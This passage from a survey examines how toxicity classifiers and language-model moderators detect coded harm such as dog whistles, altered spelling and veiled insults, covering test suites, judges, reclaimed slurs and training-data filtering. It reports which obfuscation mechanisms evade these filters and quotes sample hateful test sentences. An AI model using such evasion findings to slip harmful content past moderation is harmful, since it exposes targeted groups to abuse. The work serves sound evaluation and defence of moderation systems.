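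The same miss rate can have a different cause. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services. Perspective missed 75 per cent of the implicitly hateful statements from the ToxiGen dataset, as in the invented example, but flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful statement above a harmless one, and a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements. On a collection of real social-media posts, it missed 55 per cent of the hateful ones and flagged 22 per cent of the harmless ones. Its AUC there was 0.74, so a lower threshold would have helped less. The audit dates from 2024 and its figures are out of date, but the distinction still applies between a badly placed threshold and scores that separate hateful from harmless text poorly.

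The test should also include harmless texts, because a model can give coded toxicity higher scores without getting much better at distinguishing it from harmless text. Nario, Lees and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing*, trained a BERT classifier on comments that raters had labelled as covertly toxic. Its average score for such comments was 0.44, compared with 0.21 for a similar model without this training. But its AUC was only 0.59, compared with 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. It also gave some harmless comments higher scores, such as a remark wondering who would enter a wrestling hall of fame, which scored 0.29 instead of 0.02. On a different dataset, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, so the training did improve detection, though less than one would expect from the average scores.

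### HateCheck's tests of single abilities

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known suite, comes close to this design. It adapts functional testing from software engineering, in which each test checks one thing a program should do. The researchers listed 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29 for which they could write examples with a clear right answer, and left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

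Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, and eleven contain harmless ones that resemble them as closely as possible, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Most statements come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups. Five trained annotators checked each statement. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the statement and all others from the same template, which left 3,728. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93), as one would expect because the researchers had excluded contested topics.

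The table shows the share of cases that two models classified correctly in some of the tests. The Perspective figures date from December 2020 and use Perspective's identity-attack attribute with a threshold of 0.5. The BERT model was trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets.

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open expression of strong dislike | Hateful | 99% | 89% |
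| Implied insult | Hateful | 85% | 71% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | Hateful | 89% | 70% |
| Spaces between words removed | Hateful | 80% | 68% |
| Letters missing | Hateful | 74% | 59% |
| Spaces added inside words | Hateful | 74% | 44% |
| Digits in place of letters | Hateful | 68% | 48% |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 84% | 21% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 16% | 27% |
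| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Harmless | 4% | 13% |

Altered spelling clearly hurt both models. However, HateCheck's five spelling tests contain only hateful statements, so a scorer that flagged every misspelt sentence would pass them all. Mendelsohn and colleagues substituted dog whistles into HateCheck's hateful templates and included no harmless texts, whereas Kirk and colleagues' emoji suite and the Korean KOTOX dataset include both plain and coded harmless texts. Such controls can reveal over-flagging, as the last two rows show. Perspective did well on hateful statements partly because it flagged almost anything that combined a group's name with harsh words.

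Newer models do much better on HateCheck. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran the test on four large language models in September 2026. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Perspective scored 0.69 by the same measure in 2020.

Wang and Song then compared groups within 421 templates, so that only the group's name varied. Let e_{tg} be 1 if a model gets template t wrong for group g, and 0 if it gets it right. With T templates and seven groups, the excess error for group g is

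Δ_g = (1/T) Σ_t [e_{tg} − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_{th}].

On the hateful templates, the excess for women was 8.3 percentage points for the model Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hateful. The BERT model in the table had a similar weakness in 2020, when it correctly classified only 35 per cent of the template cases about women, compared with about 70 per cent for each other group.

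Comparing each misspelt sentence with its plain original keeps the tester from blaming the misspelling for a sentence the model would have missed anyway. Of the 32 sentences about women that Hy4 missed, nine were misspelt, but Hy4 tended to miss the plain originals as well. The correlation between its errors on plain sentences and on their variants was 0.55.

### Judges who do not know the code

If the judges don't know the code, the tester will either discard the pair because its ratings differ or count the scorer's miss as a correct answer. Either way, the test loses its most useful examples.

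Crowd-workers are often uninformed in this sense. Nario and colleagues found that raters often missed the hostile meaning of emoji. At first, raters even missed plain insults, such as "Peter is an idiot", which they overlooked 43 per cent of the time. The researchers then added two questions that asked raters to think of toxic words and of communities that a comment might demean, and the figure dropped to 5 per cent. Such questions may also have taught raters to look for offence that wasn't there. In the finished dataset, raters marked comments as covertly offensive in 38 per cent of ratings.

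Training judges takes longer but can correct some of these errors. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) asked crowd-workers to sort tweets by American hate groups and their followers into explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless text. When crowd-workers were then asked to sort the implicit hate into kinds, such as irony, stereotypes and threats, agreement was below 30 per cent, so the team trained three research assistants over seven practice rounds. The assistants reached a kappa of 0.61, which fell to 0.55 halfway through the work. They also rejected about 15 per cent of the tweets that crowd-workers had called implicitly hateful, so untrained raters can also label too many tweets as hateful.

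*SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test suite for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, had twelve native speakers trained in linguistics, three per language, judge 16,415 cases. It kept the 13,579 that met all its criteria, including unanimous agreement. Requiring unanimity makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the doubtful cases on which a scorer is most likely to go wrong.

Judges can agree with each other without knowing a code, so a tester can explain its meaning to them, with sources and dated examples, and then check that they understood it. The coded harmless texts test the judges as well as the scorer. If judges start to call those texts harmful after the explanation, it has made them too suspicious.

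### Labels and selections that depend on a scorer

Researchers have sometimes used Perspective's scores as the correct labels. If they then test Perspective on the same texts with the same model and threshold, its miss rate must be zero. Testing a different scorer measures only how closely it agrees with Perspective, including on texts that Perspective gets wrong. Similarly, the labels in the Silent Signals dataset of dog whistles came from GPT-4, so the dataset can't provide an independent test of GPT-4.

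A scorer can also distort a test if it is used to select the comments, even if it supplies none of the labels. To find comments that might be covertly toxic, Nario and colleagues looked for ones with annotations for identity attacks but low Perspective scores. Perspective was bound to do badly on the toxic comments among them, however well it detects covert toxicity in general. The dataset is useful for training and for comparing other models, but it can't show how often Perspective misses covert toxicity on a real website.

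ElSherief and colleagues made a similar choice. They used a classifier called HateSonar to remove tweets that it considered offensive, and then removed tweets with words from two lists of explicit terms. HateSonar's F1 on the labelled tweets was only 0.44, partly because of this filtering. Perspective's F1 was 0.55, and a BERT model trained on the dataset scored 0.69. These 2021 results are now out of date, and they only ever applied to tweets that had passed the filters.

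The remedy is to choose texts by source, for example by sampling a forum at random, and to have judges label them before anyone runs the scorer. If coded harm is too rare for that, a tester can use a different scorer to find candidates and disclose this in the results. This only partly solves the problem, because scorers trained on similar comments tend to miss similar things.

### Coded versions that are truly milder

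A score ought to fall if the coded version does less harm. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that this can happen. It contains 274,186 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 groups, half labelled toxic and half harmless. Over 98 per cent contain no swear words or slurs. The labels record which kind the researchers asked for, but GPT-3 did not always produce it.

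The researchers used a toxicity classifier to produce a small part of ToxiGen, favouring supposedly toxic statements that scored low. In a comparison based on 62 toxic prompts, people rated these statements 2.97 for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and statements written without the classifier 3.75. They agreed with the "toxic" label for only 40 per cent of the low-scoring statements and 68 per cent of the others. A scorer that matched these people's judgements on every statement would therefore appear to miss 60 per cent of the low-scoring statements and 32 per cent of the others. *Lost in Moderation* avoided most of this problem by using only ToxiGen statements that people had checked and, for the overall figures given above, only those on which they all agreed.

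A test of codes can avoid the same error by carefully pairing coded and plain versions. Latent Hatred could supply the plain versions, because annotators wrote out the implied meaning of each of its 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets. But a blunt statement of what a tweet implies may be more harmful than the tweet, so judges would have to rate both before anyone paired them. For a dog whistle, the judges also need to know which audience to consider, since the coded version may affect people who would reject the plain one.

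If too few pairs of texts are equally harmful, the tester can compare the fall in score with the fall in harm. Suppose a score is meant to predict the share of informed judges who would call a text harmful. If that share falls from 90 to 70 per cent while the average score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a third of the fall in score matches the fall in harm, and the rest widens the gap between the score and the norm.

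### Public test items and expired codes

Anyone can download HateCheck, ToxiGen and Latent Hatred with their labels, and the web pages used to train a language model may include them. The high scores on HateCheck in 2026 could therefore be partly due to memorisation. Memorisation would generally make a model look better than it is, so its failures, such as the missed statements about women, are stronger evidence than its successes.

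A tester can write new sentences by the same rules as the public ones, keep them private and compare a model's results on the two sets. A model that does much worse on the private sentences has probably memorised some of the public ones, provided that judges find both sets equally clear. Testing a commercial service makes the new sentences less private, because the company that runs it receives them.

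Codes also fall out of use while the test items stay the same, so a scorer can improve on old items over the years without getting better at handling new codes. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck is static and doesn't test for changes in language, and the tweets in Latent Hatred date from 2015 to 2017. Testers who record when and where people used each code can report results for old and new codes separately. New judges can check whether the older codes still carry their second meaning. Some items should stay the same from year to year so that testers can tell whether the scorer or the test has changed.

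Moving a test suite to another language can also remove controls. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin script. It omits the tests of reclaimed slurs and of harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Those tests are the closest the English suite comes to controls that put harmless text in a suspicious form.

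### Deriving the items from a definition

All these comparisons assume that the tester and the judges apply the same norm. In Wang and Song's experiment, all four models' answers differed from HateCheck's label in 26 cases, when about three would be expected by chance. In 24 of the 26, the models classified abuse such as "She should be killed" as hateful, while HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it does not target a protected group. Under a rule against threats, the models' answer would be better.

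Tests of implicit hate can also cover much more than codes. When ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets from their Latent Hatred dataset that their best model had missed, only 15 contained coded symbols. The others relied on irony, idiom, common knowledge or the way a headline was framed, so a poor result on the dataset is mostly evidence that a model has trouble inferring meaning. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which assesses datasets by the standards of social measurement, credits Latent Hatred with a clear definition and reliable labels, but finds only limited evidence that the labels distinguish implicit hate from text that is merely offensive or negative.

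*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing the definition in a form that can guide a test. This "concept spec" consists of patterns with slots. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is a text that refers to a [target group] and conveys a [hate expression] towards it. The spec defines both terms, lists the values each slot can take, and cites the theory or policy behind the pattern. In a shortened version, the first slot has four values, such as religion, and the second has three (slurs, negative stereotypes and dehumanisation), which gives twelve combinations. A tester could write plain and coded harmful texts for each combination, along with harmless texts that omit the hateful element, and see which combinations the test had left out.

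Agarwal and colleagues had a language model draft specifications in two ways and compared them with one they had adapted by hand from earlier research. The expert who assessed hate-based rhetoric, one of the paper's co-authors, gave all three the lowest possible mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. The model's drafts got 3 for level of detail, and the hand-made version got 1. The three also divided up the concept differently. Knowing the labels based on one specification removed only 35 to 51 per cent of the uncertainty about the labels based on another, so two testers who start from the same word could end up with rather different tests. The researchers did not examine whether specifications lead to better labels.

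One fault the expert found was a mismatch between a definition and its list of values. The definition of "target group" named some characteristics that were missing from the list, while migration status appeared only in the list. Wang and Song show that such an omission can make a model miss hate speech. HateCheck includes statements about immigrants, but its definition of hate speech mentions national origin and not immigration status. When they added this definition to the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, on the ground that the definition did not list immigrants. Its excess miss rate for women hardly changed, although the definition does list sex.

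## How well do current language models recognise coded harm?

Current language models detect coded wording in about 60% to 80% of the English social-media posts that contain it, depending on the model and the prompt. Deciding whether such a post is harmful is a separate task, for which there is less evidence, mostly from older models.

A scorer such as Perspective computes s(x) from the text x alone. The verdict of a language model used as a moderator also depends on the rest of its prompt, which may include a policy, definitions, earlier posts in the conversation or a list of known codes. The model can restate a post in plain words before classifying it, and it can still return a number. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, scores a text by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the text violates a given policy.

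ShieldGemma is a dedicated moderation model, a general language model that its developers trained further to label content. Such models differ in how much moderators can customise them. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists NemotronGuard, PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard as accepting new risk categories. It lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as limited to their own, although editing the policy in ShieldGemma's prompt changes its answers. Customisation makes results harder to compare. OpenAI supplies no default policy with gpt-oss-safeguard, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one to test the model, and the result partly depends on that policy.

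### Finding coded wording in 2,000 posts

Firoozfar and colleagues provide the most detailed recent results for English. They first built a taxonomy of ways to hide a meaning, sorted only by how a reader gets from the wording to the meaning. They took candidate categories from earlier taxonomies and from linguistics, tested them on 300 posts, and added categories for whatever did not fit. They stopped when another 300 posts required no new top-level category. The final taxonomy has 11 mechanisms, divided into 33 subtypes.

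The test set consists of 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to January 2026. Some contained suspected code words and the rest came from a random sample. Annotators found coded wording in 44.8 per cent of the posts. They assigned mechanisms only afterwards, so a post did not have to fit the taxonomy to count as coded.

Three models then looked for the coded wording using six prompts, all with the same four solved examples. One prompt had no taxonomy, four had taxonomies from earlier research, and one had the new taxonomy. Each table cell gives the percentage without a taxonomy, followed by the percentage with the new one.

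| Model | Posts classified correctly | Coded posts found | Uncoded posts flagged | Coded phrases located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 → 84.3 | 60 → 77 | 7 → 10 | 48 → 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 → 83.2 | 72 → 80 | 9 → 14 | 62 → 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 → 82.8 | 67 → 73 | 10 → 10 | 53 → 59 |

The models were worse at locating the coded phrase than at detecting that a post contained one, even though a rough overlap with the annotators' marking counted as a match. A moderator who uses such a model to find the coded phrase will therefore sometimes get the wrong phrase or none.

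The new taxonomy helped GPT-5.4 most. Sonnet 4.6 classified only about 20 more posts in 2,000 correctly, because it found more coded posts but also flagged more ordinary ones. Two of the earlier taxonomies made all three models less accurate than with no taxonomy. Firoozfar and colleagues think this is because those taxonomies leave out too many mechanisms. Removing any one mechanism from their own taxonomy lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points. The definition of hate speech that omitted immigrants caused a similar problem on HateCheck, so giving a model an incomplete description can be worse than giving it none.

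GPT-5.4's results also varied with the mechanism. The table shows the share of coded posts it found, with examples from the paper.

| Mechanism | Example | Posts | No taxonomy | New taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "w33d" for "weed" | 151 | 79% | 94% |
| Similar sound | "not see" for "Nazi" | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Shortening | "DV" for domestic violence | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Cipher or other fixed rule | "161" for AFA (Anti-Fascist Action) | 63 | 59% | 95% |
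| New meaning for an existing sign | "420" for cannabis | 128 | 56% | 71% |
| Word-building | "covidiot" | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Alias for a particular person or thing | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Indirect phrasing | "passed away" for "died" | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for cocaine | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Emoji and other symbols | An emoji for cannabis | 72 | 83% | 93% |
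| Another language or script | "muerte" for "death" | 10 | 40% | 80% |

Without a taxonomy, the model did best on emoji and altered spelling, where the text looks unusual. It found little more than half of the posts in which an ordinary sign had taken on a new meaning, the category closest to dog whistles. With the new taxonomy, it still missed 29 per cent of them. The gains in individual rows probably overstate how much the taxonomy helps, since the rows are the taxonomy's own categories, which the prompt described to the model.

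None of these figures measures how well a model recognises harm. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using the method to screen posts, then having a separate model or a person judge the target, intent and likely harm, but they have not tested that second stage. Models released since the summer of 2026 may do better, but no results for them seem to have appeared.

### Coded complaints in Chinese reviews

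The taxonomy also helped on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews that another team had collected and labelled, which is better evidence that it is useful beyond its makers' own data. Accuracy rose from 58 to 70 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 72 to 81 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 55 to 63 per cent for DeepSeek V4. About half of the reviews were coded, so GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing without the taxonomy. Its published averages imply that it found about 17 per cent of the coded reviews without the taxonomy and about 42 per cent with it.

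The reviews came from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, by Wan, Li and Huang. The title refers to a review whose Chinese text sounds like "not tasty" when spoken quickly, but which a translation program renders as "newspaper eat". Customers used such codes to warn other Chinese readers without the business noticing. The full collection has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded.

Wan and colleagues gave five models a definition of coded language and examples of Chinese codes. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92 per cent of the coded reviews, and 67 per cent of the reviews it flagged were coded (its precision). DeepSeek V3.2 found 79 per cent with a precision of 77 per cent, and GPT-5-mini found 80 per cent with a precision of 69 per cent. GPT-5-mini is smaller and older than GPT-5.4, so its much better result was probably due to the prompt. The four examples in Firoozfar and colleagues' prompt were English.

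Coded reviews are far rarer in practice than in either test. Wan and colleagues read all 5,391 Chinese-language reviews in a collection of American restaurant reviews and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35 per cent. Judging by its precision, DeepSeek V3.2 flagged about 3 per cent of the uncoded reviews it was tested on. If its error rates were the same on the restaurant reviews, only about 8 per cent of the reviews it flagged would be coded.

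### Restating a post before judging it

If a model misjudges a coded post because it can't read the code, it should do better with a plain version. Wan and colleagues tested this indirectly by asking models to predict a reviewer's star rating, first from the coded review and then from a version with the intended words in place of the coded ones. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better), (1/n) Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)², where r̂ᵢ is the predicted rating and rᵢ the real one.

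| Model | Uncoded reviews | Coded reviews as written | Coded reviews restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

Restating the coded reviews in plain language removed most of GPT-5-mini's extra error and much of the two small models', but it did not help Gemini or DeepSeek. Those two may already have understood the codes, or the coded reviews may be harder to rate for other reasons. The plain versions came from a dictionary compiled by people. A model that writes its own restatement will sometimes get the meaning wrong and then rate the review based on that error.

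Restating a post before judging it is safest for obfuscation, which doesn't change the meaning. Restating a dog whistle requires choosing between its ordinary and coded meanings, which is the choice the moderator is trying to make. If a model rewrites "inner city" as "Black neighbourhoods" before judging a speech about unemployment, it has already assumed that the speaker intended the coded meaning. A more careful prompt would ask for both readings and the evidence for each in the post or its context.

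Adding context automatically can introduce errors. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a program added encyclopaedia entries to a post about Donald Trump seeking visas for foreign workers. For "trump", it chose an entry about trump cards in card games.

### From recognising a code to recognising harm

Category definitions seem to help most when the harm depends on history. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to classify 4,410 short reports of antisemitic incidents at American universities by type of incident. This differs from judging a hateful post, since a neutral report can describe a hateful act, but it requires the same knowledge of tropes and symbols. Defining the categories raised GPT-4o's F1 for incidents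 involving rhetoric from 56 to 67 per cent. For physical acts such as assault or vandalism, definitions slightly reduced F1, while solved examples raised it from 56 to 66 per cent.

One report was about a chalked message, "Ye was Right", which endorsed antisemitic remarks by the rapper Kanye West without repeating them. The paper prints answers for three prompts, and only the prompt with definitions led to the label for historical antisemitic tropes.

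All of those reports described antisemitic incidents, so the classification test couldn't measure the model's false positives. Halevy and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, with definitions, to classify 224 student newspaper articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Nineteen described an antisemitic incident. The model flagged 37 articles, 10 of them correctly, for a precision of 27 per cent and a recall of 53 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 19 incidents, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. But it had classified about 94 per cent of the prepared reports as antisemitic, which shows how much easier it is to classify a short description than a long article in which the incident may be a side issue.

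Dedicated moderation models have fewer published results on implicit hate, and those results are no more encouraging. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tested BLOOMz-Guard, a three-billion-parameter model, on the Latent Hatred tweets. Its score rose from 49 to 61 out of 100 when the researchers, without retraining it, classified each tweet by comparing the model's internal representation of it with typical representations of hateful and harmless text. Those representations apparently contained information about implicit hate that the model's ordinary classification did not use. Both scores are still low, and the model is small.

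*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) examined AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers its users. The researchers took 110 offensive texts without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the group names with slurs for those groups. They concluded from AutoMod's responses that the filter relied on slurs as a sign of hate and handled context poorly. This is a matched-pair test run in the opposite direction, from implicit text to explicit, though adding a slur also makes the text more harmful.

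A general-purpose model may also fail to classify a post. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) reports that language models found more of the relevant posts than other methods, but some tweets triggered the models' content restrictions or caused other errors. A moderation system would let those posts through if it treated a missing answer as "harmless", but would remove posts in which people describe their own addiction if it treated a missing answer as "harmful".

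### The cost of greater sensitivity

A more sensitive model flags more harmless text, and the groups that moderation is meant to protect write much of that text. The clearest measurements concern slurs that their targets have reclaimed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models, four dedicated moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three such slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and a majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59 per cent of posts.

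WildGuard flagged all of the reclaimed uses as harmful and nearly all of the derogatory ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. It was built to check conversations with chatbots, which may explain some of this. For the three slurs combined, agreement between the systems and the community's majority verdict ranged from a Cohen's kappa of −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. For the slur against Black people, the highest kappa was 0.04. Answering "reclaimed" every time would have been correct in about 59 per cent of cases. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, both with definitions in the prompt.

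The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators assumed that the text's author belonged to the group in question, but the models' task, as Chance and Chang describe it, doesn't include that assumption. Some of the disagreement could therefore be about who was speaking, which is often unclear from the text alone.

Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some models' results but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. For ShieldGemma, Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and its F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the higher F1 to a general fall in scores rather than a better ability to tell the two uses apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that this ability also improved slightly,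 but answering "reclaimed" every time would have given a higher F1 of about 0.74.

The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. Some explanations of why a use was derogatory contained words from the definition of reclaimed use. An explanation that repeats the policy's terms is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy.

Counterspeech, which quotes or answers hate in order to oppose it, causes similar mistakes. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective and at least one other commercial service flagged too much of it. Newer general-purpose models seem to do better on simple cases. Given the balanced accuracy that Wang and Song measured on HateCheck in 2026, the models can have flagged at most about 9 per cent of the test's harmless sentences, which include counterspeech. Real replies are longer and less clear than test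 sentences, so the rate on a website could be higher.

There seem to be no comparable rates for current models on dialect or on posts by people describing abuse. Earlier research found that classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. In the Chinese reviews, the two annotators agreed almost perfectly and disagreed mainly about whether a spelling was a code or a dialect form. One expression that looked like a code turned out to be Beijing dialect for "pull strings". The English taxonomy counts "DV" as coded wording, so a platform that treated all coded posts as suspect would flag people who use the abbreviation to write about domestic violence.

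Better instructions can't give a model everything it needs to judge coded posts. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) proposes that a moderating model consult other models that represent particular communities when a post is ambiguous or coded. The paper reports gains in accuracy and fairness. But it is doubtful that a model can stand in for a community, since the models' judgements in Chance and Chang's test matched those of community members poorly. Asking actual members is slower, but a platform could do so only for posts on which its models give different answers.

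### Relabelling the examples that teach the mistake

Developers can also repair a classifier by correcting its training labels. The difficulty is finding the wrong ones, because veiled insults are a small share of the posts labelled harmless. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, developed an early method for this that needed only 100 known examples. It works as follows:

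1. Train a model to imitate Perspective's verdicts on a set of social-media posts, including its mistakes.
2. Give the model the 100 veiled insults, which it wrongly calls harmless.
3. Work out which training posts did most to produce those wrong answers.
4. Correct the labels of those posts and train the model again.

For the third step, the most successful measure of the influence of a training post a on a wrongly judged post b was

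I(a, b) = Σₖ ∇L(θₖ; a) · ∇L(θₖ; b).

Here θₖ stands for the model's parameters after training round k, and L is its error on a post, measured for b against the wrong label "harmless". The gradient ∇L shows how the error changes with each parameter, and training uses it to adjust them. If the gradients for a and b point the same way, learning from a also pushes the model towards its wrong answer on b. The 2,000 most influential posts included 961 veiled insults, compared with about 400 expected in a random sample of that size.

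| Labels used for retraining | Veiled insults caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Top 2,000 checked, and the wrong ones corrected | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| Top 2,000 all changed to "offensive" | 51.1% | 12.4% |
| Every label correct | 76.0% | 5.2% |

The starting figure of 1.2 per cent is so low because Han and Tsvetkov chose veiled insults to which Perspective had given low scores, so the comparison between the rows is more informative. Changing all 2,000 labels without checking them requires no human work and catches more insults than the checked corrections do, but it teaches the model that many harmless posts are offensive. Checking is worth the work of reading 2,000 posts. If one in twenty of the posts that Perspective passes were a veiled insult, about 45 per cent of the flags would be right after the checked corrections, compared with about 18 per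 cent after the unchecked ones.

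## What remains after training data are filtered by a toxicity score?

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token in a large collection of text, so developers try to keep abuse out of it. A classifier scores each document for toxicity, a program deletes those that reach a threshold, and the developers train the model on the rest. The remaining text includes every harmful document the classifier missed, and it is more likely to miss harmful documents that use coded language than those that use plain language.

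### Counting the survivors

Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents includes 900 that are harmful in plain words and 100 that are harmful in coded language. As in the invented test described earlier, the filter catches 90 per cent of the plainly worded harmful documents and 25 per cent of the coded ones. It also wrongly removes 5 per cent of the harmless documents.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
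|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99,000 | 94,050 |
| Harmful, plain | 900 | 90 |
| Harmful, coded | 100 | 75 |

The number of harmful documents falls from 1,000 to 165, which is a large improvement. But the coded share of the harmful text rises from 10 to 45 per cent. If m_p and m_c are the miss rates for plain and coded harm, then

odds(coded | harmful and kept) = odds(coded | harmful) × m_c / m_p.

In this example, filtering raises the ratio of coded to plain harm from 1:9 to 7.5:9. Any filter that misses coded harm more often than plain harm raises this ratio, though by varying amounts.

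Filtering can make coded harm more common in the training data if the filter keeps a larger share of it than of all documents. In the example, the filter keeps 75 per cent of coded harm and 94 per cent of all documents, so coded harm becomes slightly rarer. A very strict filter might make politely worded text containing dog whistles more common.

### Experiments from 2021 and 2023

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. They then trained it again on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents.

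The team had each model continue each opening in RealToxicityPrompts 25 times, and counted an opening as a failure if Perspective scored any continuation above 0.5. For harmless openings, the failure rate was 44 per cent without filtering and 28, 20 and 17 per cent with the three filters. For toxic openings, it fell from 87 to 41 per cent with the strictest filter. Human raters also found the output less toxic, so filtering reduces the kinds of harm that ordinary raters recognise. These raters were contractors with about an hour's training, who would probably have missed codes they didn't know.

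Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, it did about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and by 34 per cent on the most toxic.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on data filtered at Perspective thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, to test whether the models could still recognise toxicity (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). Models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores, were the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset, including ToxiGen, whose statements hardly ever contain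 slurs. Training on openly toxic text therefore seems to help a model recognise implicit toxicity too.

Filtering at 0.3 also lowered the average result on question-answering tasks by 2.7 per cent. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data might explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a text-quality filter removed even more data and slightly improved the average.

The same threshold can remove very different shares of a dataset. At 0.5, Longpre and colleagues removed 24 per cent of their C4 training data, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents scored that high. Welbl and colleagues used a version of C4 that had already been filtered with a word list, but that filtering had removed only about 8 per cent of the collection, so most of the difference must come from how or when the two teams scored the documents.

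### Whose text a filter removes

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the filtering of C4, whose makers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, most of them sexual or abusive. Using a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect, Dodge and colleagues found that the list had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6 per cent in White-aligned English. Only about 31 per cent of the removed pages were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, law or same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues also point out that hateful text need not contain any listed word, so a list can delete harmless pages by minorities while leaving coded attacks on them.

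Filtering with a classifier can have a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering by Perspective score increased prediction error more for African American English than for White-aligned English, and more for text about women than for text about men. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested ways to make GPT-2, an already trained OpenAI model, less toxic. One method trained it further on comments labelled non-toxic, which is close to filtering. Others used a toxicity classifier or a second model to steer its output. One steering method multiplied perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to labelled data in which minority dialects and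 identity terms occur too often in comments marked toxic.

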